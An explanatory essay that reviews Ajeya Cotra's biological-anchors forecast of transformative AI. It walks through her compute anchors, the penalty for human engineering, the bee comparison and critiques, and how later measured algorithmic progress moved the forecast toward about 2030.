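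Cotra next estimated the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Common kinds of neural network do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process a piece of input. She expected a model working at human speed to process 0.1 to 10 pieces a second, which gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose a value of about 30, so her model had about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

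She then estimated the training computation with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience (in subjective seconds) needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is a second for a slot machine but may be ten years for the founder of a company. K × P^α is the number of such horizons that training requires. Cotra took K and α from theory and the behaviour of existing models.

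Suppose K and α are both 1, so that a model needs one horizon of experience for each parameter. With a horizon of 30 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3×10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. That matches the median Epoch AI reports for Cotra's short-horizon case, the first of her three neural network anchors. She also used three other anchors, and the table gives Epoch AI's figures for all six.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
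|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three neural network anchors |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | (included above) |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | (included above) |
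| Evolution | All computation by animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon model would have cost $3×10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's annual output. Cotra assumed the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and better algorithms would halve the FLOP needed every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. If better algorithms halve the FLOP needed every 2.5 years and the US economy grows by 3% a year, the model's cost falls to a little over $400 billion in 2044, or about 1% of that year's US GDP.

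Cotra's median across all the anchors was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The median was later than 2044 partly because she gave at least 35% of the weight to possibilities that need far more computation, and partly because she capped how much algorithms could improve. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and about 78% by 2100.

### A penalty of 1 or 2.5 OOM

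Alexander's 2022 summary on Astral Codex Ten puts the penalty for human engineering at 1 order of magnitude (OOM), and Cotra's report confirms that her model uses 1 OOM more computation than the brain. But David Schneider-Joseph, a reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 post *Open Thread 422*, gives Cotra's estimate as "~2.5 OOM worse", plus or minus 1.

The two figures probably belong to different steps of the same calculation. Cotra told Filan that engineered systems tend to be "a couple of orders of magnitude worse" than evolved ones. She thought the penalty might be about 1 order of magnitude smaller for a transformative model, because it doesn't have to be as powerful as a human brain or do as many things. This left a net penalty of 1 order of magnitude. Starting from exactly 2.5 would leave 1.5, and her second line of evidence, which compared AI systems with animals and suggested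 a smaller penalty, could explain the remaining difference of 0.5.

Schneider-Joseph's main objection was that the efficiency of dialysis machines and solar panels has little to do with how good machine-learning algorithms were in 2020. The same comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

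Cotra's own assumptions show why this is a serious problem. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every 2.5 years, they reduce it by 2.4 orders of magnitude in 20 years. The penalty should therefore have been much larger in 2000 than in 2020, and should be much smaller in 2040. A method that gives the same penalty for all three years can be right for at most one of them.

The comparisons also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. Cotra's penalty was supposed to measure how much more computation an engineered algorithm needs than a brain to do equally well, and none of Christiano's nine rows measures that. Even his row for the V100 chip is about hardware, and Cotra's forecast already includes the cost of inefficient chips through the price of computation.

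### Honeybees and image classifiers

Comparing an AI system with an animal tests the algorithm, because if the two do similar amounts of computation and one is clearly more capable, that one has the better algorithm. Cotra judged that DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program used about as much computation as a honeybee and was about as impressive. Alexander wrote that he had no idea what that meant, and asked whether the bee was supposed to be impressive at multiplayer games or at stinging people.

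*How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, guicost's write-up of work done as an Open Philanthropy intern, makes a narrower comparison that is easier to check. It compares bees with an image classifier on learning to recognize a category from very few examples. The figures for bees came from a 2004 experiment in which bees entered a maze, saw a sample picture, and then had to fly to the one picture out of four that matched it. They had trained only on finding identical pictures, but in the test they had to find a different picture of the same category, such as another landscape or plant stem. They chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

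guicost estimated that 60% on four choices is equivalent to about 55% on five. The classifier, from a 2019 paper, scored 72.8% on a roughly similar test with five choices, and was the least accurate of the models that guicost considered.

guicost used Carlsmith's figures for human neurons to estimate the computation in a bee's brain, which has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. The parts that handle vision and learning came to about 4×10⁹ FLOP/s. guicost assumed that a bee takes five seconds to choose, so each choice uses about 2×10¹⁰ FLOP. The classifier needed about 2×10⁷ FLOP per image, so in this case the engineered algorithm was about 1,000 times more efficient than the evolved one. Cotra had assumed that engineered algorithms would be worse.

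The comparison fails the first condition for a fair one, because the classifier only sorts pictures, while a bee also uses its eyes to fly and find food. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, guessed that this biased the result by a factor of about 50, which would reduce the classifier's lead to 20-fold. The five-second figure is also a guess, and guicost noted that the bees needed far fewer practice tasks than the classifier. Still, the result would have to be wrong by 4 OOM to support a penalty of 1 OOM. guicost concluded that the result broadly supported Cotra's approach, because a much larger mismatch would have cast doubt on using brains at all.

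### How much the penalty moves the date

An order of magnitude (OOM) is 3.3 doublings. If hardware and algorithms each double in efficiency every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two, the computation a developer can afford doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year. Each extra OOM of required training computation delays the forecast date by 3.3 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Once spending stops growing, computation doubles only 0.8 times a year, and the delay rises to about 4.2 years. On Cotra's assumptions, spending would reach its limit in about 2042, so the longer delay applies to dates near her median.

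A penalty on model size counts twice in the neural network anchors. A model that does ten times as many FLOP per second also has about ten times as many parameters, so it needs more training data. If the data grows in proportion to the parameters, a penalty of 1 OOM adds 2 OOM to the training computation. The same penalty adds only 1 OOM to the genome anchor, where the number of parameters is fixed, and nothing to the evolution anchor.

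guicost's work gives a rough check on the combined effect. Putting the bee result into Cotra's model reduced the size of a transformative model from about 10¹⁶ to about 10¹² FLOP/s and moved the median from around 2050 to around 2035. That is 15 years for 4 OOM, or almost 4 years per OOM. Cotra's penalty of 1 OOM therefore added about 4 years to her forecast, and using 2.5 OOM instead would have added roughly another 6. (guicost recommended a much smaller change, to 2045, because the bee estimate was so uncertain.)

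Other choices mattered more, such as the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. It ranges from one second to more than 30 years, or 9 orders of magnitude. Her estimates for the training computation span about 22 orders of magnitude in all.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* rejected the whole approach, including the attempt to choose the right penalty. He extended his point about the brain's 20 watts to computation, arguing that brains and computers use FLOP/s as differently as they use energy, so matching the brain's FLOP/s is as uninformative as matching its watts. He also expected researchers to find new methods that could not be modeled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress.

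Alexander gives a similar example in his 2022 post. A Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships notices that the moon already travels through space. The scientist concludes that space travel will arrive when shipbuilders can make a ship as big as the moon.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the world were different in several ways:

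1. Researchers had a sensible measure of power use that left out waste and counted only the power that did useful computation.
2. AI systems reliably got better as they used more of this power.
3. Their power use was only now coming within a few OOM of the brain's.
4. They were only now succeeding at tasks such as vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers had never managed to reduce to rules.
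5. They had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the time they used as much power as an insect.
6. No other measure fitted these facts better.

Even then, he would have used the forecast as one tool for thinking about the subject and not as the source of his probabilities.

Watts clearly fail to meet these conditions. ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts, thousands of times as much as a brain. Computation does much better, especially on the second condition, since training with more of it has made models more capable for over a decade. The evidence is weakest for the fifth condition, because it depends on comparisons like the one with bees.

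Karnofsky answers the claim that computation is as arbitrary a measure as watts. His answer doesn't show that a model needs as many FLOP/s as a brain, and his conditions don't require it. But if more computation reliably produces better models, a mistake in converting between brains and models only changes the predicted date. At 4 years per order of magnitude, an error of two orders of magnitude would shift it by about 8 years.

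A forecast with errors of that size is better for setting limits than for picking a year. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have pointed out to him but still finds the method useful for setting limits. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the year when that becomes affordable is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. Someone could find a cheaper way sooner, while a shortage of suitable training data could cause delays.

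Open Philanthropy mainly needed to know whether there was a substantial chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If so, funding research on existing kinds of AI made sense, but if not, Cotra told Filan, slower projects such as working with high school students would have become more attractive. A believable case for an early date mattered more than an exact median.

### What the forecast got wrong

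Alexander returned to the forecast in a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, which draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Crox used Epoch AI's data to check the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, which counts both the amount of computation and the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year.

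Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of chips, although they ignored that developers were also training for longer. Their large error was in expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it roughly tripled each year. Measured in orders of magnitude, that error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7. The rest came from computation growing faster than they expected.

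Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative tasks because researchers can't yet work on them directly, as they could with the image test. Later research found that the rate of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching an old image classifier was an easy task. Even the study's original rate would have been too slow, since halving every 16 months implies an improvement of only 68% a year.

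The table shows how this error interacts with the penalty for human engineering, using the medium-horizon anchor and assuming that training data grows in proportion to parameters. The first column of dates uses the prices and budgets described above. The second starts from the roughly 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and multiplies that amount by 10.7 each year.

| Penalty for human engineering | Date at Cotra's rates | Date at the measured rate |
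|---|---|---|
| None | 2038 | 2029 |
| 1 OOM | 2044 | 2031 |
| 2.5 OOM | 2056 | 2034 |

Removing Cotra's penalty while keeping her growth rates brings the forecast date forward by 6 years. Correcting the growth rates while keeping her penalty brings it forward by 13 years, and also removing the penalty brings it forward by only 2 more. The penalty matters less when progress is fast, because each order of magnitude takes only about a year to overcome.

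Cotra's full model gives a similar picture. Its median was 2052, and current estimates centre on roughly 2030, so the error is about 22 years. If the right penalty was zero, the comparison with nature caused about 4 of those years, and most of the rest came from algorithms. The comparison's share would be larger if engineered algorithms were already better than the brain's in 2020, as the bee result suggests. The comparison also affected the lifetime anchor, which she raised partly because other technologies perform worse than nature, but that anchor had only 5% of the weight.

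The 2030 date comes from Crox's rerun of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers. Davidson had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research, so the corrected growth rates account for the remaining 13 years, the same as in the table. Alexander thinks correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones.

Some readers suspect that the error was not an accident. One commenter on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review suggested that social pressure had decided Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that she would have adjusted other inputs if her figure for algorithms had produced a startlingly early date. Alexander disagreed, arguing that Cotra had almost no other research on algorithmic progress to choose from and that her other inputs were roughly right. Another commenter had read the original report, put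 different values into Cotra's model and got a date of about 2030. This suggests that the model's structure was sound but that its answer depended heavily on who chose the inputs.

Yudkowsky had argued that transformative AI would arrive earlier than Cotra thought, either because existing methods would succeed sooner or because researchers would replace them. Alexander thinks nothing since 2020 has changed AI that fundamentally, and that progress has mostly followed measurable trends in computation, as Cotra expected. But he credits Yudkowsky with being right that her forecast was too late.

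### The forecast in late 2026

Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective training computation should have reached about 10²⁹ FLOP by late 2026, measured relative to 2020 algorithms. That exceeds the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP, but is about three orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor and more than five below the medium-horizon one. At the same growth rate, developers would reach those two anchors in about 2029 and 2031.

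If algorithms improve threefold a year, the computation needed falls by 2.9 orders of magnitude in six years. That more than cancels the 2 orders of magnitude that Cotra's penalty added to training in the neural network anchors, so the state of algorithms in 2020 now matters much less than how fast they are improving.

AI systems can also work on much longer tasks. METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. A model with a 27-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. Cotra's effective horizon instead measures how much experience a model needs to learn from, but Alexander uses time horizons as a rough guide to it. Twenty-seven hours falls within Cotra's medium range of 17 minutes to 12 days. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that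 rate, they would pass 12 days of continuous work in about a year.

Transformative AI, as Cotra defined it for her forecast, has not arrived. She meant AI that makes the world economy double every 2.5 years instead of every 25. That is growth of about 32% a year, and no large economy is growing nearly that fast.
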